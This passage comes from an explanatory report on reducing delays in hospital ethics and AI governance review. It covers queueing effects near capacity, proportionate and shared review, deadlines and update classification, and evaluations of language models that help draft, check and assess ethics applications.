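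A rough check from England suggests the committee's share could be higher. Committee members there gave more than 75,000 unpaid hours in 2024, according to the Health Research Authority's *Performance report 2024-25* (2025). Committees across the UK gave opinions on 3,869 studies that year, which works out at about 19 hours per study. The true English figure could be higher, because the count includes studies from the rest of the UK, or lower, because some of the hours may have gone to amendments. Many of these studies were more complicated than a review of old records.

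Measurements of the staff hours hospitals spend on their own AI assessments are hard to find. Stanford requires a formal assessment of every proposed AI tool. The ethical part, described in Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, includes interviews with the people affected and a written report, which clearly takes much longer than checking a form. Measuring whether a tool improves patients' health can cost even more than such an assessment. Angus, Khera and colleagues warn in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that it could cost more than developing the tool.

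### Why waits grow sharply near capacity

A committee that can handle ten projects a month may seem safe with nine and a half. In the simplest model of a queue, however, the average time from a project's arrival to its decision is:

time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per month, with capacity for 10 | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months (6 days) |
| 8 | 0.5 months (15 days) |
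| 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 10 months |

Reviews are delayed because reviewers cannot carry unused time over from a quiet week to a busy one. A busy week leaves a backlog, which they can clear only with spare capacity. At 9.5 submissions a month, they have so little spare capacity that one backlog often remains when the next begins.

The formula assumes that projects arrive independently and at random, that one reviewer takes them in order, that nobody withdraws, and that review times vary considerably, following an exponential distribution. It gives a long-run average, which exists only if the reviewer can handle projects faster than they arrive. Real committees have several members and meet on fixed dates, and a monthly meeting alone adds about half a month to the average wait. Actual waits will therefore differ from the formula's, but most queues get much longer as arrivals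 approach capacity.

Small changes can make a large difference at that point. When 9.5 projects arrive each month, raising capacity from 10 to 11 projects a month cuts the average time from two months to 20 days. Making reviews more predictable also helps. If every review took exactly the same time, the average would fall to just over one month without any extra capacity. Incomplete applications lengthen the average because they come back. If eight new projects arrive each month and reviewers also reread one and a half returned ones, the average time per reading rises from half a month to two months.

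According to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review* (2026), UK applications for its lighter form of review rose by about 30 percent between August and November 2023. The median review time rose from the usual 20 days or so to 26 days in the last quarter, then returned to normal. Committees close to capacity would have slowed much more, so these probably had spare time or found some quickly.

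American AI governance committees may be worse off. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) claims that submissions outpace decisions by nearly three to two. If a committee received 15 projects a month and decided 10, it would have 60 waiting after a year, enough to fill six months at that rate. The formula would not apply because the queue would keep growing. The claim comes from a press release promoting the company's own report, so it needs independent confirmation.

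### Lighter review for low-risk projects

Proportionate review saves time by giving low-risk projects less attention. In the UK, a small subcommittee reviews by email or online, without a full meeting, studies that raise no material ethical issues. In 2025, 30 percent of studies took this route, and the median time was 20 days for the ethics opinion and 45 for full approval. Some of the difference from ordinary review must be because these studies are simpler.

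Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, also matches the depth of its AI reviews to the level of risk. This Week Health reports that slightly more than half of its AI requests are low risk and get a light review. Tools that affect patients directly or work with less human oversight get a more rigorous review and a monitoring plan.

A project may be put in the wrong review category. The Health Research Authority had to move several studies from proportionate review to full meetings, which frustrated the applicants. An AI tool can also become riskier after approval, for example if doctors start to use it for sicker patients. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a proposal for AI in virtual-reality psychotherapy, deals with this by regularly scoring each tool's risk and sending the tool for fuller review if any part of the score rises by a point.

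### Shared forms and shared reviews

A single form that stored each answer once would spare applicants from entering the same details repeatedly, without dropping any questions. In Hannover, Linderkamp and colleagues counted eight forms and 17 pages for one study of old records, with 32 duplicated entries. Applicants had to enter details such as the title, date and department up to seven times.

Johns Hopkins Medicine (2025) has a single entry point for all new technology requests, from which staff can escalate a proposal to specialist groups. Its plan for AI includes a council of internal and external experts. A single entry point could also work for all five approvals in the X-ray example. The team would describe the data once, and the privacy, security and ethics reviewers would each read that description and ask only the questions they still need answered.

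A shared form can easily grow because every group wants its own questions on it. Germany made its ethics forms consistent nationwide in January 2025, and Linderkamp and colleagues think the paperwork for studies of old records has increased since. A mistake on a shared form also reaches every reviewer, so at least one group should check the important answers against the original documents.

Hospitals can also accept another site's review. At UT Southwestern, the median time for this ranged from 9 to 45 days, depending on the month, compared with 38 to 85 days for review by the hospital's own full board. At Mount Sinai, however, the whole process took a median of 70 days, ten days longer than full-board review. Confirming that an outside board would do the review alone took a median of 31 days.

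Shared review saves time only if local sites don't repeat it. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed a brain injury study through approval in many countries. The median approval time was 98 days where one central approval covered a whole country, 189 days where other centers still needed extensive local review, and 50 days where centers needed only a local decision. *Impact of using routine healthcare data on the efficiency of implementation trials* describes a British trial that gained time from central approval but lost it seeking permission from 144 health boards and trusts.

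The main risk of relying on another hospital's review of an AI tool is that the tool may work less well elsewhere, as the pneumonia algorithm did. A hospital could reasonably accept another site's findings on consent, contracts and the company's data practices, but it should still test the tool on its own patients.

### Deadlines

Deadlines seem to work for the step they cover. UK ethics committees have 60 days to give an opinion on a drug trial under a combined review with the medicines regulator, and they met this limit in 99.8 percent of cases in 2025. They can move much faster in an emergency. The Health Research Authority (2026) describes an Ebola vaccine trial submitted for review on June 24, 2026. A committee reviewed it five days later and gave its final opinion on July 13.

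When a deadline covers only part of the process, people may speed up that part and neglect the rest. Almost every combined review in the UK finishes on time, but many studies still start late. Reviewers under pressure might also approve a project too quickly, or ask an unnecessary question if that pauses the deadline. The deadline should cover the whole process from application to first use, with separate records of the time each group takes. The Health Research Authority is changing its reports to show more clearly how long sponsors wait, and expects some reported times to be longer as a result.

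A deadline for reviewing an AI tool also needs a rule for what happens if the committee misses it. Approving the tool automatically would be dangerous if it were a treatment agent. It would be safer to escalate the review automatically to a senior manager, provided that the manager can add staff or remove a duplicate step.

### Which updates need a new review?

If a hospital had 20 AI tools that each changed monthly, reviewing every update would take 240 reviews a year, but reviewing none would let a company turn an approved tool into something quite different.

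The UK already separates substantial from non-substantial amendments to ordinary studies, and almost two thirds of the 21,407 amendments in 2025 were non-substantial. Ethics committees took a median of 19 days to review an amendment, so a similar rule for changes to AI systems could prevent many short delays.

*ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* suggests a checkpoint before any major update. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the update collects new kinds of data, performs worse for any group of patients, or changes the rules for stopping treatment or calling a human. Applied to the sepsis model discussed earlier, such a rule might work as follows:

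- *No new review:* a change to the color of an alert. The team records it.
- *A short technical check:* retraining on newer records for the same purpose. Staff rerun a fixed set of past cases and compare the results for each group of patients.
- *A new review:* use in children, a new source of data, or permission to order antibiotics without a doctor.

Small updates can add up to a large change, so the technical check should compare each version with both the previous version and the one the committee approved. The developer should not have the final say on an update's category, because a lighter review saves the developer time and money.

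Some committees avoid repeated approval by classifying a project differently at the start. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital whose ethics committee treated a language model as a "practice study", which let staff use and improve the tool without a formal trial protocol. This was reasonable because the tool was optional and clinicians still made the decisions. A similar classification would be much harder to justify for an agent that acts on its own.

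### An owner for the questions

Forms tend to grow because it is easy to add a question after an incident and risky to remove one. Someone needs the authority to add and remove questions. The Health Research Authority is streamlining the form that its committee members complete. Boston University surveys investigators after each new study is decided, and it publishes the results. In the first half of 2026, 38 percent strongly agreed that its application software was easy to use, by far the lowest score, and the IRB is working on the software and its guidance.

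A hospital could put one person in charge of its AI template. Each time reviewers used the template, they would mark the questions that led to a change in the project or a request for evidence. Once a year, the person in charge would check the unmarked questions and delete those that repeat questions on another form or refer to obsolete technology.

The number of times a question has changed a decision would, on its own, be a poor guide to whether to delete it. A question that changed nothing in 100 reviews could still matter in up to about 3 percent of projects. A question about what happens when the software fails may rarely change a decision but prevent a death when it does. The owner should therefore ask what harm a question is meant to prevent before deleting it. The hospital should also name a deputy so that the work continues if the owner leaves.

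### Is ethics review worth the delay?

Some researchers regard ethics review as bureaucracy without proven benefit. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* gives this view some support. It describes two study plans that were submitted to 34 ethics boards. No board objected to either plan, but the final votes took 0 to 130 days, with a median of 38.5. For these studies, most of the reviews caused delay without affecting whether the research could go ahead. One study went on hold for scientific reasons after 15 boards had decided, though the boards may not have been able to foresee this.

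In the English chest program, every panel procuring AI tools had to consider equity, but interviewees said this did not generally change which tool they chose. Some saw it as "box-ticking".

Committees change many projects. In Mozambique, more than 90 percent needed more information or a correction before approval. That figure alone is weak evidence that review helps, because a correction could involve anything from a missing signature to a dangerous dose. A safety assessment in the English program is a better example. The assessors asked how a trust would make sure staff were trained before using the AI tool, since the computer system did not control access individually. The trust decided to keep a training log, which the assessors recognized would be harder to manage in an emergency department, where more staff use the system.

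The harm that reviews prevent is difficult to measure. Researchers may also abandon a bad idea because they know a committee will see it, and such projects never appear in the statistics. The study of 34 boards could not detect either benefit. It measured how long boards took to review two plans that they all found acceptable, so it gives little evidence of how often they would stop a dangerous one.

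Linderkamp and colleagues accept the need for ethics approval but want a simpler process for studies of old records, which pose little risk to the patients whose records are used. Their argument is good for most such studies but weaker for AI, because a model trained on old records can later harm other patients.

The complaint about delays is most convincing when many committees review the same low-risk project, and much weaker when a risky tool is getting its first independent review. Health systems could test which projects need full review by randomly assigning low-risk ones to light or full review, then comparing the delays, the changes reviewers requested and any later problems.

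### Hospitals with nobody to do the review

An AI tool in a small hospital may face no delay because nobody reviews it. Price argues, in an article that The Regulatory Review summarizes, that the reviewing then falls to individual clinicians. Advisory Board (2025) reports a survey in which only 22 percent of respondents said they could produce a complete record of their AI use for regulators or insurers within 30 days. At large medical centers, 34 percent were confident they could, compared with 15 percent at small hospitals.

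Even large hospitals may be unable to test a tool properly. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. If he is right, a small hospital that relies on a larger one's testing may get less assurance than it expects.

Small hospitals could share a review committee, using the English networks as a partial model. Those networks pooled experts to choose tools, and some let one lead trust manage the contract while the others agreed in advance to adopt it. The hospitals would need to give the shared committee authority to decide on their behalf, or each would still have to repeat the approval.

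Some checks have to be done locally, but they can be short. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR* has a one-page version for individual practitioners, which covers data, bias, cultural harms and other risks, and names the clinician who signs off. A small hospital could combine such a page with the shared committee's report and a silent test on its own patients. A hospital that cannot arrange this should not let the tool act without a clinician's approval, and should ask the supplier or a larger partner to test the tool before the hospital uses it on patients.

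## Using language models to assist ethics review

Incomplete and unclear applications cause some of the delay in ethics review, and a large language model can comment on a draft in less than a minute. Several universities already offer such software to researchers, and some bioethicists want committees to use it as well. It could do four different jobs:

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
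|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing an application | A draft, or the researcher's answers to questions | New text, or a list of likely ethical problems | The researcher, who chooses what to submit |
| Checking completeness | The application and the committee's requirements | Missing items and inconsistencies | Committee staff, who return the application or pass it on |
| Drafting an ethical assessment | The application, ethical principles and perhaps past decisions | A list of ethical issues with suggested changes | The committee, which approves or refuses the study |
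| Summarizing logs of AI decisions | The full record of an AI agent's decision | A short summary | Reviewers, who judge the decision and choose whether to open the full record |

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) describe ethics approval as currently the most human-centered step in biomedical research. Even in their most automated scenario, where AI prepares the documents and predicts what approval will require, humans check the work and sign it off.

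### Helping researchers prepare an application

The simplest aid is a list of prompts. Northeastern's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers instructions to paste into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They include a request for a preliminary review of all the documents against the university's policies and a rule against adding procedures or altering the study's scientific intent. The University of Virginia's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* describes an open-source chatbot, still in development, that helps researchers work through an application's questions.

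App State, a university in North Carolina, launched a proofreading tool for ethics applications in June 2025. A researcher uploads a draft application and receives comments on inconsistencies, clarity and possible exemption within 15 to 30 seconds. More than 80 percent of applications there need edits, but the university's announcement gives no figures on whether the tool helps.

Grohmann (2025) presents *EthicAlly*, a more ambitious prototype for the social sciences and humanities. Steph Grohmann heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution. Many social scientists in Austria have no ethics committee of their own. A researcher enters a proposal, a field and a country. EthicAlly sends these to the model Claude Sonnet 4 with detailed instructions, which Claude helped to write, and returns a report within a minute. The report compares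 the proposal with standards such as the Declaration of Helsinki, scores the ethical risk from 1 to 5 and suggests changes. EthicAlly does not review clinical research, mainly because unqualified advice on it could cause legal problems in Austria.

Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 fictional proposals, which ChatGPT wrote around ethical problems she specified. In one, a surgeon planned to interview patients on the ward he ran. The consent procedure looked adequate, but patients who depended on the surgeon for their care might not have felt free to refuse. EthicAlly identified the conflict, gave the proposal the highest risk score and recommended that someone independent recruit and interview the patients.

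EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24 of the 25 proposals, including some in which ChatGPT was instructed to hide the problem as if deceiving a committee. The exception was a plan to offer homeless people incentives to join the labor market, which EthicAlly initially classified as harmless. Grohmann concedes that many human reviewers would have agreed.

That is a good result for a prototype, but a tool that flagged everything would also have found the problems, and Grohmann does not report how often EthicAlly raised needless objections. In its report on the surgeon's study, EthicAlly suggested considering whether to exclude patients whose pain medication might impair their judgement. In a study of recovery from joint replacement, that could rule out many of the people the researcher wanted to interview. The sample was also small, so one miss in 25 is compatible with a true miss rate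 of up to about 20 percent. And because a language model wrote all the proposals, they may be less muddled than real applications. Grohmann plans to use human-written proposals in future tests.

### An agent that writes the application

*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes CARIS, an agent that plans a study of existing patient data, drafts the IRB documents, trains a prediction model and writes up the results. It asks the researcher questions and turns the answers into sections of the application. In three test projects, experts went through three or four rounds of revision with the system. The research plan and IRB documents took about 2 to 2.5 hours, but Kim and colleagues did not time anyone doing the same work by hand.

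Claude Sonnet then graded the IRB documents against 25 items. CARIS ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so models from the same family wrote and graded the documents. All three applications passed every item on completeness and consistency. Two lost marks for missing statements on conflicts of interest and regulatory compliance, and two for language that non-experts would struggle to follow. The grader was useful because it caught omissions that remained after several rounds of human revision. But Kim and colleagues report no human grading of these documents, so what the grader missed is unknown.

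They did use a human evaluator for the final research reports. Claude judged the reports 96 percent complete, while the human judged them 82 percent complete. Claude accepted a promise to share computer code on request, where the human wanted a public copy, and it often failed to notice mistakes in figures. (Kim and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.70 between the two. If their percentages are shares of the same yes-or-no items, kappa could not exceed about 0.32, so the agreement figure needs an explanation.)

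### Will committees receive more applications?

Committees have started to receive applications written with the help of AI. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Thomas Harter, chair of the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, describes study plans that members concluded were written by AI because they departed from the institution's usual format. His board now asks applicants whether they used AI.

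It is less clear whether easier drafting has increased the number of applications. UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) shows a 9 percent rise in applications at one Colorado university. The Health Research Authority reports that UK ethics committees reviewed 3.1 percent more applications in 2025. Neither institution attributes the increase to AI, and funding or student numbers could explain it equally well.

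Even a small increase in applications could cancel the benefit to committees. If a model cut the time per application by 10 percent, 11 percent more applications would use up the saving, and waits grow sharply when a committee is near capacity. Longer applications would also add work, because an applicant can use a model to turn two sentences into a page with little effort, but every member has to read the page. Boards that ask about AI use, as Harter's does, could compare the length of applications written with and without AI and count how often they return each kind for revision. In the meantime, they could set word limits.

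### Checking an application for completeness

A completeness check is easier to test than an ethical assessment because most of its questions have a right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three models on 32 standard queries about the participant information sheets in six clinical trial applications. The queries covered the Health Research Authority's standards and details such as undefined abbreviations. Two blinded reviewers assessed the answers.

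Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate and invented information least often. It took about 7 minutes per application, while ChatGPT-4o took 14 and Microsoft Copilot took 23. The reviewers rated 78 percent of its answers "very good", compared with 57 percent for ChatGPT and 45 percent for Copilot.

Those minutes measure how long the software takes, not how much time it saves. Suppose a staff member takes 40 minutes to check an information sheet by hand. If they can verify each of the model's 32 answers in 30 seconds, they need 16 minutes and save 24. If each answer takes a minute and a half, they need 48 minutes, 8 more than checking by hand. The saving depends mainly on how easily staff can compare an answer with the document, so it helps to ask the model for the relevant excerpt or page number.

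*Ethical review of clinical research with generative AI* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could extract the main elements of Japanese study documents, using mock materials from the health ministry. GPT-4o identified the research objectives with 80 percent accuracy and the study design with 100 percent. The models had trouble reading complex PDF files, so in practice they might fail to read a table and wrongly report that the applicant left the information out.

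UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025) describes an add-on that the University of California, San Francisco, is building with the software company Huron. It would check whether applicants have classified their projects correctly and flag compliance gaps in FDA-regulated research. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarizes a study in which AI tools gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review. The investigators thought the tools could reduce delays but wanted humans to verify the output.

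### Drafting an ethical assessment

In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024), Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan discuss their test of four language models as reviewers. They gave the models seven case studies and asked about matters such as vulnerable participants, risks and the use of a placebo. The models answered every question, but with a single prompt they did poorly in some cases at judging whether a placebo was suitable and at identifying risks to participants and ways to reduce them. Additional prompts produced better answers.

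The improvement is less reassuring than it sounds, because a reviewer must already suspect a problem to ask a follow-up question about it. The models also wrote consent documents, some of which used jargon or omitted potential risks. These were early models, including GPT-3.5, and, as Grohmann suggests, the published cases may have been in their training data.

Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025), in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, also gave an early version of ChatGPT descriptions of invented studies, each no more than 100 words long. One study would take blood from people with dementia and compare a protein with their test scores. ChatGPT listed consent, privacy and fair selection, and explained what to tell participants about a placebo, although the study involved no treatment. Its list for a brain-imaging study of depression was nearly the same, but added a point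 about protecting participants' mental health. A committee that received such lists for every application would soon stop reading them.

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compared how language models and people reviewed a real research proposal to collect YouTube and TikTok beauty-product videos aimed at or made by young girls. Two experienced ethicists reviewed the proposal independently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times.

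The two ethicists raised 12 issues between them but agreed on only three: privacy, biased data and the vulnerability of the children. All ten AI reports included those three, as well as whether the researchers could justify doing without consent, which only one ethicist had raised. Some AI reports mentioned data security, which neither ethicist did. Bias in the selection of subjects appeared in every GPT-4o report but in none of Claude's.

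None of the ten AI reports covered whether the project legally involved human subjects, a question that an IRB has to settle before any other. One ethicist did raise it. The other ethicist raised the environmental cost of the AI tools, which no AI report mentioned either. Both models averaged 7.6 issues per report, and Hey and colleagues suspect that this reflects the usual length of a chatbot's answer more than the number of problems in the proposal.

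They could not count false alarms, because nobody had established which issues a correct review should contain. Human committees are also an inconsistent standard for comparison. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* describes Japanese review boards where some comments consist of little more than "no issues", while others assess the aims, design and risks in turn. Researchers could give both people and models the planted-fault test suggested earlier for templates. They would need to use current models, since the ones in these studies are several generations old.

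### Summarizing logs of AI decisions

None of these studies tested a model on the logs of a clinical AI agent. In the interview *Chat-IRB?*, Joel Seah, a bioethics researcher at the National University of Singapore, includes summarizing research applications among the simple uses of AI he calls "low-hanging fruit". Summarizing an agent's decision is riskier because a patient is unlikely to know if the summary omitted the option that would have suited them, whereas an applicant can complain if a committee overlooks part of an application.

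The constructed pancreatic cancer log would make a good test case. Researchers could prepare several dozen logs, each with an outdated test result, a discarded treatment option or a missing conversation, and check whether the summaries mentioned it. A hospital that uses summaries before anyone has run such a test should have reviewers read some randomly chosen logs in full, including logs whose summaries look unremarkable.

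### Has anyone measured the time saved?

No published trial from 2026 appears to have measured how much time a language model saves a working ethics committee. In November 2025 Seah told Kusterbeck that IRBs were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, though some were becoming more open to it. He expected commercial boards to move first because they can afford to build the software quickly. One of them, Univo IRB, had already launched AI features for administrative work in September 2025. Its press release claimed that they gave these tasks "unparalleled speed and quality" (Univo IRB, 2025), a claim that needs independent evidence.

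App State could compare the share of applications that needed edits, and the staff time spent on each application, before and after June 2025. Careful researchers may be more likely to use the tool, so randomly inviting some applicants to use it would give clearer evidence than comparing users with non-users.

### Objections and replies

**Confidentiality.** An application can contain commercial secrets and unpublished ideas as well as personal information. EthicAlly sends proposals to Anthropic's servers outside the EU, and users must confirm that they have removed personal details. Grohmann considers this inadequate for a full-scale service and hopes to move to an open-source model. CARIS lets the model request analyses without direct access to patients' records, but this does not protect the research idea. Hey and colleagues uploaded their entire test proposal to the free versions of two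 commercial chatbots, although they kept it out of the published paper for intellectual property reasons.

**Invented citations.** Harter warns that AI tools sometimes cite "phantom research." A false reference in an application could make a dangerous procedure look well established. Staff can find most of these by looking them up, but when a cited paper does exist, they also need to check that it supports the claim.

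**Deference to the draft.** Doctors who use AI usually have the training to question its advice. Seah points out that many IRB members have no comparable training in ethics, so they may find it harder to dispute a fluent ethical assessment. Members can also give too much weight to a model's agreement. One of EthicAlly's informal testers found that the software's output supported a position of theirs that fellow committee members had criticized as too strict. But EthicAlly tends towards caution about vulnerable people, so its output may reflect that tendency more than the merits of the case.

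A committee could require members to read the application and write down their concerns before they see the model's draft. Members would then form an independent opinion, but the committee would save less time. None of the studies described here tested this requirement. To test it, researchers could remove a serious issue from a model's draft, then show the draft to half the members before they read the application and to the other half afterwards. If the first half missed the issue more often, the order of reading would matter.

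A general model may lack information about a hospital's policies or why a local community distrusts researchers. Seah, Brian Earp and their colleagues therefore propose adapting models to individual IRBs. Such a model could prompt a board to justify a decision that departs from the board's own precedents. Grohmann objects that a model trained on a biased committee's decisions could repeat the bias, for example against qualitative research. App State takes a simpler approach and lets its staff edit the tool's instructions. Fukataki and colleagues found that customized versions of ChatGPT were more accurate and consistent than standard prompts, but they tested how well the models extracted facts from documents, not knowledge of a community.

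A model that grades another model's work may overlook the same things, even if a different company made it. The ten reports in Hey and colleagues' study came from two companies' models, and all omitted the same two issues. Having a person check a sample is safer, and the gap between 96 and 82 percent in the CARIS evaluation shows why it is worth the effort.

### Where chairs and bioethicists disagree

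None of the people quoted here wants a model to approve research, but they differ on how involved it should be in the committee's judgement. Grohmann would limit it to helping researchers improve proposals before submission. Hey and colleagues also see the most value early in a project, and they would have scientists and institutions start experimenting immediately where privacy is not a concern.

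Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, would let IRBs use AI to sort applications and check that they are complete. She considers it unreliable for a full ethical review of a new or complex study. Earp and Seah are more hopeful about software built for IRBs, partly because some American IRB offices have only one person, but Earp asks who would be responsible if the AI missed something important. Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that critics fear boards will rely too much on AI and that it will repeat existing biases, and that they are especially concerned about commercial boards.

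Harter worries that researchers already count on the IRB to catch their errors, while the IRB counts on researchers to make sure the science is sound. If one model drafts the application and another drafts the review, each side has more reason to assume that somebody else has checked. He wants a named person to take responsibility for every AI-assisted study plan. The same rule would suit committees, with one member signing for each assessment that a model helped to write. Completeness checks need fewer safeguards because staff can compare each of the model's answers with the document.
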